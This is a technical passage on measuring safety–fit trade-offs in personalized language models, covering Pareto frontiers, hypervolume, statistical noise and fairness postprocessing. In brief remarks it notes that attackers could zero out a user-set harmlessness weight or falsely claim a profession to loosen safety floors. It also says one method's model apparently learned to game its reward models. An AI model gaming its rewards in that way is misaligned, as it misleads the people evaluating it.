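The simplest method gives everyone the same setting, averages the results and repeats this for each setting. It produces only the first two rows. The third row has almost as much fit as the first and avoids most of its safety loss. Mixing the two shared settings to reach an average fit gain of 6 would lose about 3.9 points of safety instead of 1. A curve of averages at shared settings can therefore make personalization look more dangerous than it has to be.

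A developer doesn't need to try every assignment, which would be impossible with many users. It is enough to choose a price λ for each point of safety and give each user the setting with the highest value of

fit gain − λ × safety loss.

At λ = 1, user 1 scores 9 under the weak constraint and 4 under the strong one, while user 2 scores −5 and 1. The rule picks the third row, as it does for any λ between 1/7 and 6. Both users get the same λ but different constraint strengths. However, the developer must test every setting for every user, and often train a model for each.

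Using the same λ for every user can still allow a large loss of safety for one person if their fit improves enough. If a third user could gain 30 points of fit for a safety loss of 10, the rule would accept the exchange at λ = 1. A developer who thinks no user's model should lose more than 1 point of safety would instead give each user the best-fitting setting within that limit. Users 1 and 2 would keep the settings they get at λ = 1, but the third user would not.

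Safety can also fall much more for some users than the average shows. In a harder part of PS-Bench, Guo and colleagues worded harmful requests to match each fictional user's life. Adding MemOS to Qwen3-235B raised the average share of harmful replies from 11.4 to 29.3 percent. For Evan, whose conversations are mostly about daily routines, the share rose from 6.6 to 15.9 percent. For Deborah, who has lost people close to her and relies on the assistant emotionally, it rose from 15.8 to 40.8 percent.

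Average fit can also hide a poorly served user. On Personal-LLM, one of Dong and colleagues' methods learns from all users together while keeping a separate description of each. It averaged 0.84 accuracy across the eight users, compared with 0.81 for separate models. But for the user whose tastes differed most from the majority's, it scored 0.57, while the separate model scored 0.71. Averaging hypervolume across users could hide such a person just as easily.

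One remedy is to report the spread across users as well as the average. Vijjini and colleagues calculate the root-mean-square distance of users' points from the average point, where each point combines utility and safety. A small value means the average describes most users fairly well.

### Choosing a setting from 30 to 300 choices

Giving each user a different setting requires knowing something about that user's curve. Dong and colleagues tested how well a reward model can adapt to a new user from 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs. Without adaptation, a model trained on existing users predicted 74 percent of the new user's choices. Fine-tuning it on the new user's pairs lowered accuracy slightly, to 71 percent with 30 pairs and 72 percent with 300.

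Group Preference Optimization, which trains on many users to predict a person's choices from a few examples, did much better. It reached 83 percent accuracy with 30 pairs and 85 percent with 100, which matched separate models trained on the full dataset. The users were artificial and never contradicted themselves, so real people would probably need more pairs. The experiment didn't measure safety.

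Choosing a constraint strength is even harder, because the developer has to hold back some pairs to compare the settings. If a third are held back and the model's true accuracy is 75 percent, the standard error is about 14 points with 30 pairs (10 for testing) and 4 points with 300 (100 for testing). Neighboring settings may differ by only a few points of fit, so with 30 pairs the best-scoring of eight settings could easily have come first by luck. Testing every setting on the same pairs and rotating which pairs are held back would reduce the noise, but having only 30 choices would still limit how precisely the developer can compare settings.

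Safety is easier to measure than fit because the developer can send the same harmful requests to every user's model without any user's input. If a model responds safely to 95 percent of 300 requests, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. A sensible procedure would be to use the safety test to rule out some settings, start each user at a shared default among the rest, and change it only when the user's choices clearly support doing so.

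Choosing a constraint for each user can be worthwhile even if the developer sometimes chooses wrongly. Suppose the developer in the two-user example knows that one user should have the weak constraint but mixes up the two users one time in five. The expected fit gain is 5.5 points and the expected safety loss is 1.6. Reaching the same fit by mixing the shared settings, weak for both users and strong for both, would lose about 3.4 points of safety. If the developer only guesses which user is which, the expected result is the same as tossing a coin between those shared settings. Each mistake gives user 2 the model that loses 8 points of safety, so even rare mistakes matter if that loss is unacceptable.

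### Letting users set the weights

A system can let the user choose a setting instead of inferring one. The user gives each objective a weight, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the system returns a model that matches those weights.

*Rewarded Soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) does this by averaging model weights. The developer fine-tunes one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, starting both from the same model. For a user with the weights above, the final model is

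0.7 × helpful model + 0.3 × harmless model,

where the sum combines every number in one model with the corresponding number in the other. This often works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to remain compatible. Two training runs can then supply a whole series of operating points, although each still needs testing.

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the source of the P-SOUPS data, applied the idea to expertise, informativeness and style. Each attribute has two opposite options, so six trained models can serve eight kinds of user. With ten such attributes, 20 models could serve 1,024 kinds of user.

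An averaged model only approximates one trained directly on the user's weighted objectives. Later methods instead train a model that takes the weights as an input. *Panacea* (2024) builds them into a LoRA adapter, so one adapter covers the whole range. *PARM* (2025) gives them to a reward model, which steers an unchanged language model as it generates text. Developers can use SURF (Jiang et al., 2026) to choose which weights to try.

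Many people would struggle to say whether helpfulness should have a weight of 0.7 or 0.6. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) estimates the weights from a user's choices. It treats each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few rewards shared by everyone, so a small number of preference pairs has to determine only a few weights.

Methods of this kind can produce proper curves, usually by trying a grid of weights and scoring the replies with reward models. Because the grid stands in for users, a good curve shows that the model responds to the weights, but not that a person who asks for a weight of 0.7 will like the result.

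### Should harmlessness be a weight or a floor?

If harmlessness is one of the objectives, the user may be able to turn it down. Consider again a harmful request with which the reference model complies 1 percent of the time, and a KL penalty of β = 1. Suppose that the helpfulness reward scores compliance 4 units above refusal, and the harmlessness reward scores it 6 units below. The exact solution then gives:

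| User's weight on harmlessness | Net reward for complying | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 0 | 4 | 36% |

A fixed floor would let the user choose any weight on harmlessness that keeps compliance at or below, say, 1 percent. For this request, the weight must be at least 0.4. If compliance were 8 units more helpful instead of 4, the weight would have to be at least 0.57. Limiting how far the user can lower the weight is therefore not enough to guarantee a floor, so the developer has to constrain the model's behavior.

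The best argument for a per-user weight is that people disagree about what is harmful, and a single standard imposes the developer's view on all of them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a model that ignores a person's expertise or communication style fails that person, however well it does on benchmarks. The paper also treats the safety risks of personalization as a central concern.

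In a bachelor's thesis, *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, Slanina (2026) tested whether a system can match people's different tolerance for toxic language. Slanina used ratings from real people to estimate which kinds of toxicity each person disliked. Llama-3.1-8B then wrote eight replies to each prompt, and a scoring program chose one to suit that person. Error was the difference in toxicity between the chosen reply and the one the person had preferred, so a reply that was too mild also counted as an error.

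This was a before-and-after comparison. All four scoring programs reduced the error by 23 to 28 percent, but they all chose milder text than people preferred. One person who asked how supporters of an abortion ban justify its effects on poor women preferred a direct answer, but one program chose a vague, sanitized one. That choice would improve a conventional safety score. The estimates of people's tolerance were rough because, as Slanina acknowledges, they depended mostly on how much toxic text each person happened to see.

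Tolerance for insults is a good candidate for a weight because the user bears most of the consequences. The argument is much weaker for fraud or violence, where the victims have no say in the setting. An attacker would set the harmlessness weight to zero. A system that infers the weights could also lower it by accident for a user who just likes direct answers.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues for limits on personalization even when the main risk is to the user. It would let people adjust low-stakes matters such as tone, length and format fairly freely, but keep personalization subordinate to privacy, autonomy and protection from manipulation. It holds that a system isn't better just because it predicts what a user will accept. The PS-Bench results support some caution, since Deborah, the user who relied most on the assistant emotionally, also had one of the largest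 losses of safety.

Someone has to decide where to set a safety floor, and a single level may be too strict for a nurse asking about overdoses and too loose for a person in crisis. *PSG-Agent* (2025) varies the floor by user. It builds a profile from the conversation, scores each request's risk for that user from 0 to 100, and then allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses but offers an alternative, or refuses outright.

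This could protect the vulnerable users in Kempermann and colleagues' study, but anyone can claim to be a nurse. PS-Bench shows that even an honest profile can make a harmful request look legitimate. A developer could reduce that risk by setting minimum restrictions for everyone and letting a profile only add to them, but then a real nurse would gain nothing from disclosing the job.

The most defensible approach seems to combine adjustable weights for harms that fall mainly on a consenting user with a floor for serious harms and harms to others. The floor reduces fit only for users who would otherwise choose a model below it. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, a minimum safety of 0.93 makes no difference to someone who would have chosen A or B. Someone who would have chosen C has to take B, and their fit falls from 0.80 to 0.68.

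## How one technique is said to dominate another

When researchers say that one method beats another on fit and safety, they may have compared two models or two whole curves. These claims come in four main kinds, which get stronger as they cover more of the frontier.

### From one point to a whole curve

The weakest claim is that one operating point dominates another. For example, the per-user reward models dominated the shared one on each of Dong and colleagues' three datasets.

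Such a result is weak evidence of how the two methods compare at other settings. Suppose method X produces model B from the earlier example (fit 0.68, safety 0.94) and a second model (0.75, 0.85), while method Y produces D (0.65, 0.92) and C (0.80, 0.90). B dominates D, but C dominates X's second model, so the inventors of X and Y could each publish a true comparison in which their own method wins.

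A stronger claim is that a method gives better fit at equal safety, or better safety at equal fit. In Yang and colleagues' news experiment, AsFT matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with far fewer harmful replies. Two methods rarely get the same score, so a researcher usually has to adjust one until it matches the other, and the result then holds only at that score.

Comparing hypervolumes takes the whole frontier into account but reduces it to one number. The strongest claim is that one curve is nowhere worse than another. *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) calls one set of points better than another if, for every point in the second set, the first set has a point at least as good on both measures, and the reverse is not true. A developer could then choose the better method without first deciding how much safety to require.

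Li and Yao note that competing methods seldom produce sets related in this way, which is one reason researchers use hypervolume. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) explain in *The Hypervolume Indicator* that a set that is better in this sense always has the larger hypervolume, as long as the worst point lies below all the points being compared. However, a set with a larger hypervolume isn't necessarily better in this sense.

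### Calculating hypervolume

Take A (0.60, 0.98), B (0.68, 0.94) and C (0.80, 0.90), and let the worst point have fit 0.50 and safety 0.80. Each model dominates a rectangle that stretches from the worst point to the model's own position. The rectangles overlap, so it is easiest to cut their combined area into vertical strips:

fit from 0.50 to 0.60: 0.10 × (0.98 − 0.80) = 0.0180

fit from 0.60 to 0.68: 0.08 × (0.94 − 0.80) = 0.0112

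fit from 0.68 to 0.80: 0.12 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.0120.

The hypervolume is the total, 0.0412. Adding D would change nothing, because B's rectangle already contains D's.

Now suppose that A and B come from one method and C from another. The winner depends on the worst point:

| Worst point (fit, safety) | A and B | C | Larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.80 | 0.0292 | 0.0300 | C |
| 0.50, 0.85 | 0.0202 | 0.0150 | A and B |
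| 0.40, 0.80 | 0.0472 | 0.0400 | A and B |
| 0.50, 0 | 0.1732 | 0.2700 | C |

Lowering the worst point's safety adds a strip along the bottom of each area, and the strip is longest for the method with the best-fitting model. Lowering its fit adds a strip along the side, which is tallest for the method with the safest model. A distant worst point therefore favors methods that reach the ends of the frontier, as *R2 v2* (2024) notes, while a close one excludes any model beyond it. With a worst safety of 0.90, for instance, C would not count. In Li and Yao's example, moving the worst point turns a win of 44 to 40 into a loss of 48 to 49.

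Fit has a natural worst value, the 0.50 that guessing achieves, but safety has none, so researchers often derive the worst point from the data. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, take the lowest score that any compared method got on each measure and subtract a tenth of the range. If A, B and C are the only models, this rule puts the worst point at (0.58, 0.892), and A and B beat C by 0.0056 to 0.0018. Suppose the researcher then adds a poor third method, whose only model has fit 0.78 and safety 0.50. C dominates that model, so the frontier doesn't change. But the worst safety value falls to 0.452, and C now wins by 0.099 to 0.050.

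*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a similar rule but takes the range only from points that no other point dominates, which would prevent this particular reversal. *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization* (2026) sets both the scale and the worst point from a reference frontier alone, so a method under test can't shift them. A developer could also use the lowest safety score they would accept for deployment, provided they choose it before seeing the results.

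### Changing the scale

Reporting safety as 94 percent instead of 0.94 multiplies every hypervolume by 100 but does not change the ranking. Guerreiro and colleagues accordingly describe hypervolume as independent of scaling. Tu, Gandy and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, warn that its sensitivity to scale can mislead. The two statements are compatible if the warning is about nonlinear rescaling, which stretches some parts of an axis more than others.

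A realistic example is a logarithmic scale for unsafe replies, which treats a drop from 20 to 10 percent as equal to a drop from 4 to 2 percent. This suits someone who cares about halving the remaining risk. In powers of ten below an unsafe share of 20 percent, A scores 1, B scores 0.52 and C scores 0.30. With a worst fit of 0.50, the hypervolume is 0.142 for A and B together and 0.090 for C, whereas C was slightly ahead on the ordinary scale with the same worst point.

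### A hypervolume claim in practice

Lee and colleagues trained a single model, MAESTRO, to follow weights written in the prompt, such as 80 percent harmless and 20 percent helpful. They compared its frontier with those of five other methods, including Rewarded Soups and Panacea, and reported hypervolumes for MAESTRO and four of the others. The weights stood in for users, and reward models scored the replies, so the experiment involved no individual people.

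On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's average hypervolume over five runs was 10.59, compared with 9.48 for the next best method, Bone Soups. The difference is about ten times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also report the highest hypervolume for MAESTRO on a task that trades brief summaries against faithful ones, but the difference there (1.478 versus 1.470) is only 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the result is a tie.

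A second measure ranked the methods differently on the summary task. Lee and colleagues calculated the average weighted reward that the model received when asked for each set of weights. Panacea ranked first on this measure and MAESTRO third, though Panacea had the lowest reported hypervolume. Hypervolume counts a good reply regardless of which weights produced it. If a user asks for mostly faithful summaries and gets brief ones, the brief ones can still increase the hypervolume. The average weighted reward may therefore be more relevant to personalization.

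### When curves cross

In the example of A and B against C, the two curves cross, so which method is better depends on how much safety a developer requires. A developer who requires safety of at least 0.93 does best with B, while one who accepts 0.90 does best with C.

Hypervolume averages over this disagreement by adding up how much fit a method offers above the worst point at every possible safety minimum, with equal weight for each minimum. The developer will probably have only one minimum in mind, and the method with the better fit there may have the smaller hypervolume. Reporting where the curves cross is more useful. A developer who isn't committed to either method can keep both and choose from the combined frontier of A, B and C.

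In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tuned two kinds of classifier, a random forest and a linear model, on data about credit applicants. After they tried 200 settings of each, even a pessimistic estimate of the random forest's hypervolume was higher than an optimistic estimate of the linear model's. But some of the linear models offered trade-offs that no random forest dominated, so Feurer and colleagues declined to call either method better in general.

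The result can also depend on the language model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA made both of their Llama models safer but less accurate than ordinary LoRA did on all four tasks, while the Qwen models followed a different pattern.

### A limit on the share of failures

*Beyond Average Safety*, by Entesari and Fazlyab, argues for its new method by comparing fit at roughly equal safety. The experiments use task data mixed with harmful examples and do not study individual users.

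The method starts from a set of harmful or sensitive requests paired with safe replies. For each pair, Δ is the rise in the model's loss on the safe reply since fine-tuning began. A pair counts as a failure if Δ exceeds a threshold τ, and the share of failures must stay at or below a limit α. Entesari and Fazlyab use τ = 0.1 nats and α = 0.05. A rise of 0.1 nats makes a reply about 10 percent less likely, so at most one safe reply in 20 may have a larger drop in likelihood.

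Training can't work with this share directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of failures the same. The method instead gives each pair a score of

max(1 + β × (Δ − τ), 0)

and keeps the average score at or below α. Every failure scores more than 1, so the share of failures can't exceed the average score.

With their setting of β = 10, the score is 10Δ when the loss has risen and 0 otherwise. The method therefore limits the average rise to 0.005 nats, without letting improvements on some pairs cancel increases on others. This is stricter than the limit it replaces. If every safe reply got worse by 0.01 nats, none would count as a failure, but the average score would be 0.1, twice what the method allows.

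At each training step, the method computes the change that would most help the task. If that change would raise the average score too quickly, the method makes the smallest correction that prevents it. It estimates the score from ten pairs at a time, so the limit holds only approximately.

### Six models on one frontier

Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each of three models on 5,000 replies labelled safe, and they call the result the aligned model. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. A classifier judged the replies to 700 harmful requests, and 200 questions tested the task. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, with averages over three runs for the four fine-tuned versions:

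| Version | Harmful replies | Accuracy | Most accurate of the six for harm limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.633 | from 0.637 up |
| SafeGrad | 0.495 | 0.542 | from 0.495 to 0.637 |
| Untouched base model | 0.430 | 0.280 | from 0.430 to 0.495 |
| New method | 0.360 | 0.267 | from 0.360 to 0.430 |
| Aligned model | 0.350 | 0.170 | from 0.350 to 0.360 |
| AsFT | 0.348 | 0.138 | from 0.348 to 0.350 |

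None of the six dominates another. Going down the table, each version is safer and less accurate than the one above it.

The new method does not dominate even SafeLoRA, which scored 0.358 for harm and 0.135 for accuracy. SafeLoRA was about half as accurate, but it gave harmful replies to about one fewer request in every 700. Strict dominance can therefore depend on a difference too small to matter in practice.

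None of the methods that aim at low harm dominates the untouched base model, because the base model is more accurate at arithmetic. The first stage of training, on safe replies, reduced arithmetic accuracy from 0.280 to 0.170, and the new method recovered most of that loss. A developer who could accept the base model's harm rate of 0.43 would have done slightly better at arithmetic by not training at all.

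### Who learns most at the same level of harm?

Entesari and Fazlyab argue that methods should be compared by how much the model learns while its harm rate stays at the aligned model's level. They reject the lowest harm rate as the criterion because a model can achieve it by learning nothing.

The argument is strong because AsFT and SafeLoRA stayed close to the aligned model's harm rate but ended up less accurate than that model, while the new method gained almost 10 points. With Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the other two models, the new method was also more accurate on arithmetic than the other two methods, and its harm rates were near those of the aligned models.

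But the comparison leaves out methods whose results fell at other harm rates. The baselines used their inventors' published settings, so SafeGrad appears only at a harm rate of 0.495. With a heavier safety weight, it might have reached 0.36, but we can't tell from one operating point whether it would then have been more or less accurate than the new method. The question of unequal tuning, discussed later, also applies here.

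The results also change when the data contain less harmful material. With 5 percent harmful examples instead of half, the new method had a harm rate of 0.386 and an accuracy of 0.395. SafeGrad's harm rate was about 3 points higher, at 0.415, and its accuracy was 23 points higher, at 0.623. The new method also exceeded the aligned model's harm rate of 0.350, and AsFT and SafeLoRA were closer to it. A rule that methods must stay at the aligned level therefore needs a stated tolerance, and one wide enough to admit the new method might need only a little widening to admit SafeGrad. A person's own history probably resembles this milder case more than one in which half the examples are harmful.

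The aligned level is also a questionable standard for two of the three models. Training on replies labelled safe raised the harm rate from 0.553 to 0.786 on Llama and from 0.434 to 0.546 on Qwen-3.5-9B. A method that keeps Llama at the aligned level therefore leaves it considerably more harmful than the model the developer started with. The untouched base model dominates the new method in five of the nine combinations of model and task.

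Entesari and Fazlyab report another defense, Antibody, in a separate table because it also replaces the first stage of training. On Llama, it dominated the new method on all three tasks. However, it started from a much safer model, with a harm rate of 0.426, so this comparison needs a correction for the different base model.

On arithmetic, the new method probably learns more than AsFT or SafeLoRA at their published settings when all three stay near the harm rate of the same aligned model. The evidence doesn't establish that the new method's whole curve lies above theirs or SafeGrad's.

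### How much of a difference is noise?

A safety score is a share of test prompts, and its standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of safe replies and n the number of prompts. For a model that is safe on 95 percent of 200 prompts, this gives about 1.5 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 92 to 98 percent. To separate a model that is 94 percent safe from one that is 96 percent safe, with different prompts for each, a researcher would need about 900 prompts per model just to make the margin of error as small as the difference.

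Giving both models the same prompts makes it much easier to tell which is safer. Suppose X fails on 10 of 200 prompts and Y on 20. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference of 5 points is a little under two standard errors, which is not quite convincing. Now suppose both models fail on eight of the same prompts, so X fails alone on two and Y fails alone on 12. If the models were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3 percent of the time. The same totals are now much stronger evidence that X is safer, because the prompts that both models fail don't help distinguish them.

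Fit also needs an interval, so an operating point is better drawn as a small box. Under a cautious test, X dominates Y only if the lower ends of X's intervals are above the upper ends of Y's on both measures. In the Qwen arithmetic results, the new method's accuracy was 1.3 points below the untouched base model's. With 200 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the new method might actually dominate the base model.

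Fit also varies between people. Suppose 20 users each supply 15 held-out choices and the model predicts 70 percent correctly. Treating these as 300 independent choices gives a standard error of 2.6 points. If the model's true accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for the wider population is about 3.4 points. More choices from the same 20 users can't bring it below 2.2 points, so a more precise estimate for people in general requires more users.

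### Repeating the training

Training adds noise beyond that from the test prompts, because retraining the same method with a different random seed can produce a noticeably different model. Across three runs on Qwen arithmetic, the new method's standard deviation was 5.2 points for harm rate, almost three times the error from having only 700 prompts, and 11 points for accuracy.

Three runs are very few for estimating an average. If results roughly follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction. For the new method, the interval runs from 0 to 0.54 for accuracy and from 0.23 to 0.49 for harm rate. The advantage over AsFT in the Qwen table is therefore less certain than it looks from the averages, though similar results on the other two models make it more believable.

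Wide intervals also weaken the claim that a method stayed at the aligned level. Entesari and Fazlyab describe the new method's harm rates as at that level or statistically indistinguishable from it. With so few runs, a difference of several points could easily go undetected. A stronger test would be to choose the largest acceptable increase in harm rate beforehand, such as 2 points, and check that the whole interval for the increase lies below it.

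Averages can also hide differences between runs. In another comparison on the same model and task, Entesari and Fazlyab report a harm rate of 0.303 and an accuracy of 0.140 for their method, both well below the averages of 0.360 and 0.267. One explanation is that the method reaches a different trade-off in each run, sometimes learning more and sometimes staying safer. In that case, the average point may not resemble any model that training produced. Plotting each run as its own point would show this, but separate error bars for harm and accuracy would not.

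### Choosing on one dataset and reporting on another

The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. If eight models are all 95 percent safe and each answers a different set of 200 prompts, the highest score will be about 97 percent on average. On a new set of prompts, that model would score about 95 percent. The same bias affects every point on a measured frontier.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the SafeLoRA version with the lowest harm score, so the 2.50 percent they report for Llama-8B is probably a little too low. Entesari and Fazlyab chose settings for their method using Qwen-3.5-4B and film reviews, which is also one of the nine combinations in their main results. Their arithmetic results avoid that problem because they didn't use arithmetic to choose the settings.

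The usual remedy is to choose models on validation data and report their scores on separate test data. Feurer and colleagues point out that, when this is applied to frontiers, some of the chosen models may dominate others on the test data. Deleting the dominated models and recalculating the hypervolume would overstate the result, because a user who relied on the validation scores might have picked one of them. Someone could also exploit this rule by submitting a huge number of models and using the test data to select among them.

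Feurer and colleagues calculate two frontiers from the test scores of the models chosen on validation data. The optimistic frontier keeps the models that no other chosen model dominates, and the pessimistic one keeps the models that dominate none of the others. If the two frontiers' hypervolumes are far apart, the choice made on validation data was unreliable. On this test, one method beats another only if its pessimistic hypervolume is higher than the other's optimistic one.

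In the credit experiment, increasing the number of random forest settings tried from 200 to 500 raised the validation hypervolume from 0.643 to 0.656. On the test data, the optimistic hypervolume rose from 0.627 to 0.638, but the pessimistic one fell from 0.606 to 0.572. The extra search made the frontier look better but made picking a model from it riskier. By the dominance test, the random forest beat the linear model after 200 settings, but after 500 neither beat the other.

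For personalized models, both measures need this split. A researcher could choose the settings using half of each user's held-out choices and half of the harmful requests, then report results for every chosen setting on the other halves, including any that turn out to be dominated. With 30 choices per user, each half would have only 15, too few to learn much about one person, but they could still support a comparison averaged over many users.

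New prompts don't help if the problem is the scoring model. Lee and colleagues rescored each method's existing replies with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the frontier of another method, Rewards-in-Context, collapsed. That method seems to have learned to write replies that scored well on the original reward models, which was not quite the same as being helpful or harmless.

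## Different base models and different constraint levels

Precise scores on fresh data can still give a misleading comparison. Suppose one paper adapts a recent, very safe model and another adapts an older, weaker one. The first paper's method may look better only because it started from a better model. Or suppose two papers start from the same model, but one method stops at a safety of 0.95 and the other at 0.90. The less safe model will often fit the user better, even if its method is worse.

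Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that both errors distorted years of research on fair classifiers, and they found a way to correct for them. They studied models that predict facts about people from survey data, and judged them on accuracy and on equal error rates across racial groups. Their experiments did not involve language models or adaptation to individual users.

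### Equal error rates through group thresholds

This kind of classifier gives each person a score and approves those whose score reaches a threshold. In an invented example, a lender's model approves 80 percent of the people in group 1 who would repay and 20 percent of those who wouldn't. In group 2, it approves 60 percent and 10 percent. The larger of the two gaps between the groups is 20 points, among people who would repay, so creditworthy people in group 2 are refused twice as often as those in group 1.

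The lender can narrow the gap by lowering the threshold for group 2 only. Suppose the model then approves 70 percent of the people in group 2 who would repay and 22 percent of those who wouldn't. The larger gap is now 10 points. If half of group 2 would repay, accuracy in that group falls from 75 to 74 percent.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It is called postprocessing because it leaves the trained model unchanged. They aimed for equalized odds, which requires both approval rates to be exactly the same in every group. If two groups have no useful pair of rates in common, the method has to decide some cases at random, and every group ends up with error rates that the worst-predicted group can also reach.

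Most competing methods only bring the groups' rates close together, while exact postprocessing makes them equal, so comparing the two means comparing different constraint levels. Cruz and Hardt removed this difference by letting postprocessing leave a gap of up to r between any two groups' rates. In the lender's case, the new threshold satisfies r = 0.10 but not r = 0.05. For any r, they find the most accurate thresholds by linear programming, a fast, standard optimization method. Repeating this for different values of r gives a whole frontier from one trained model.

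### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt correct for different base models by running the procedure in reverse, which they call unprocessing. They take a model produced by a fairness method, keep its scores, and choose the group thresholds that maximize accuracy with no limit on the gap. This shows how good the model's scores are apart from the fairness constraint.

Here is an invented case in which a new method appears to beat postprocessing:

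| Model | Accuracy | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple model, unconstrained | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Simple model, postprocessed to r = 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Simple model, postprocessed to r = 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| New method, as published | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| New method, unprocessed | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| New method's scores, postprocessed to r = 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

A paper might report an accuracy of 0.79 for its new method against 0.74 for a baseline. One point of that 5-point advantage comes from allowing a fairness gap of 0.05. The other 4 come from better scores, since the new method's model is 4 points more accurate even with no constraint. The new way of enforcing fairness contributed nothing, because ordinary postprocessing of the same scores also gives 0.79.

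### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from a US census survey, such as predicting income or employment, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. They ran every task with four racial groups and again with only the two largest. They also used a medical survey with 49,075 records and three groups, for a total of 11 scenarios.

Each scenario included 1,000 trained models, from 20 approaches with 50 randomly chosen settings each. Four approaches used a standard learning algorithm alone: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks or logistic regression. The other 16 combined one of these algorithms with one of five fairness methods, which alter either the training data or the training itself.

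They then unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They postprocessed that single model at many values of r and compared the resulting curve, on separate test data, with all 1,000 original models. In every scenario, the curve matched or beat every other model, within 95 percent confidence intervals.

Some of the 11 scenarios were easy tests. On two of the census tasks with two groups, unconstrained models already had gaps below 0.01, which left almost nothing for a fairness method to improve. The medical survey had wide confidence intervals, so a modest advantage for another method could have gone unnoticed. The four-group census results are the strongest evidence because they combine large samples with substantial gaps, such as 0.38 for the most accurate model on the income task.

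In three of the five main tasks, a fairness method produced the model that was most accurate after unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt conclude that the method helped there by producing better scores, which ordinary thresholds could then use.

Extra computing might explain some of this. Two of the fairness methods took 10 to 100 times as long to train as plain gradient boosting, whereas postprocessing added little to the training time. Most of the added time was spent calculating scores, and finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds. The whole study used 20,526 processor-hours. A few slow methods raised the average training job to 112 minutes, compared with a median of 10.3. But only one of the three winning fairness models used a slow method. The other two used a fast one that removes correlations with race from the data, so computing time is a less convincing explanation for them.

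### When thresholds are not enough

Theory gives a reason to expect this result when the scores are good. The ideal score is the true probability of the outcome given everything known about the person. Let d be the largest difference between the actual and ideal scores in the share of people above any threshold, within any group and outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro prove that

loss after postprocessing ≤ best possible loss with equal error rates + 2√2 × d.

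If the loss is the share of wrong predictions, d = 0.01 means that postprocessing is at most 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the best possible fair classifier. With d = 0.05 the limit is 14 points, so a better method could be much more accurate. Cruz and Hardt think gradient boosting probably comes close to the ideal score on large tables of survey data, but they did not test images or text.

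Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, had already constructed cases where postprocessing fails badly. In one, with an adjustable parameter set to a particular value, group membership predicts the outcome correctly 95 percent of the time and another feature does so 90 percent of the time. A yes-or-no classifier trained to make the fewest errors uses only group membership, so it gives everyone in a group the same answer. Postprocessing can then equalize the error rates only by reducing the classifier to guesswork, with 50 percent errors. Using only the other feature would have given equal error rates and 10 percent errors.

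A probability score would have kept the information from both features, so this failure doesn't contradict the theorem. But Woodworth and colleagues also found failures with scores when they restricted the kinds of model that training could produce, for example by limiting the number of features. Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models.

A frontier made from one model's scores can lie below the frontier of all possible classifiers. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020), a method for diagnosing fairness trade-offs, calculates the two separately, so a developer can see whether a poor trade-off comes from the task or from the model.

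### FRAPPÉ and later tests

Thresholds use only a person's score and group. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, replace them with a correction that can depend on everything known about the person:

new score = original score + correction.

One approach leaves the original model frozen and trains only a correction. The correction's training objective penalizes changes to the original model's outputs and adds λ times a measure of unfairness, which can be taken from methods normally applied during training. KL-penalized personalization has a similar form, in which the user's reward supplies the correction.

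Ţifrea and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression and related models, the objective for correcting a model after training differs only by a constant from the objective for training with the penalty from the start, so sweeping λ gives the same frontier either way. They have no such proof for neural networks, but the frontiers they measured were similar, even when a simple linear correction adjusted a three-layer network. On one income dataset, producing the frontier by correction took 11.7 minutes, including training the original model, compared with 85.4 minutes for the method that retrained everything.

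The equality did not hold when few training records included the person's group. The method applied during training overfitted its fairness penalty and lost accuracy, while the correction kept both fairness and accuracy. FRAPPÉ also reduced unfairness by 32 to 53 percent compared with a leading postprocessing method, and raised prediction error by no more than 2 percent. This suggests that a correction with access to more information can sometimes beat one that depends only on the group.

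Later tests mostly favor group-specific thresholds, with exceptions. Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that for many fairness measures, the best trade-offs always come from group-specific thresholds, whatever technique produces them. Some of these thresholds accept the people with the lowest probabilities instead of the highest. The proof handles one fairness measure at a time, so it doesn't cover equalized odds, which requires two rates to match across groups.

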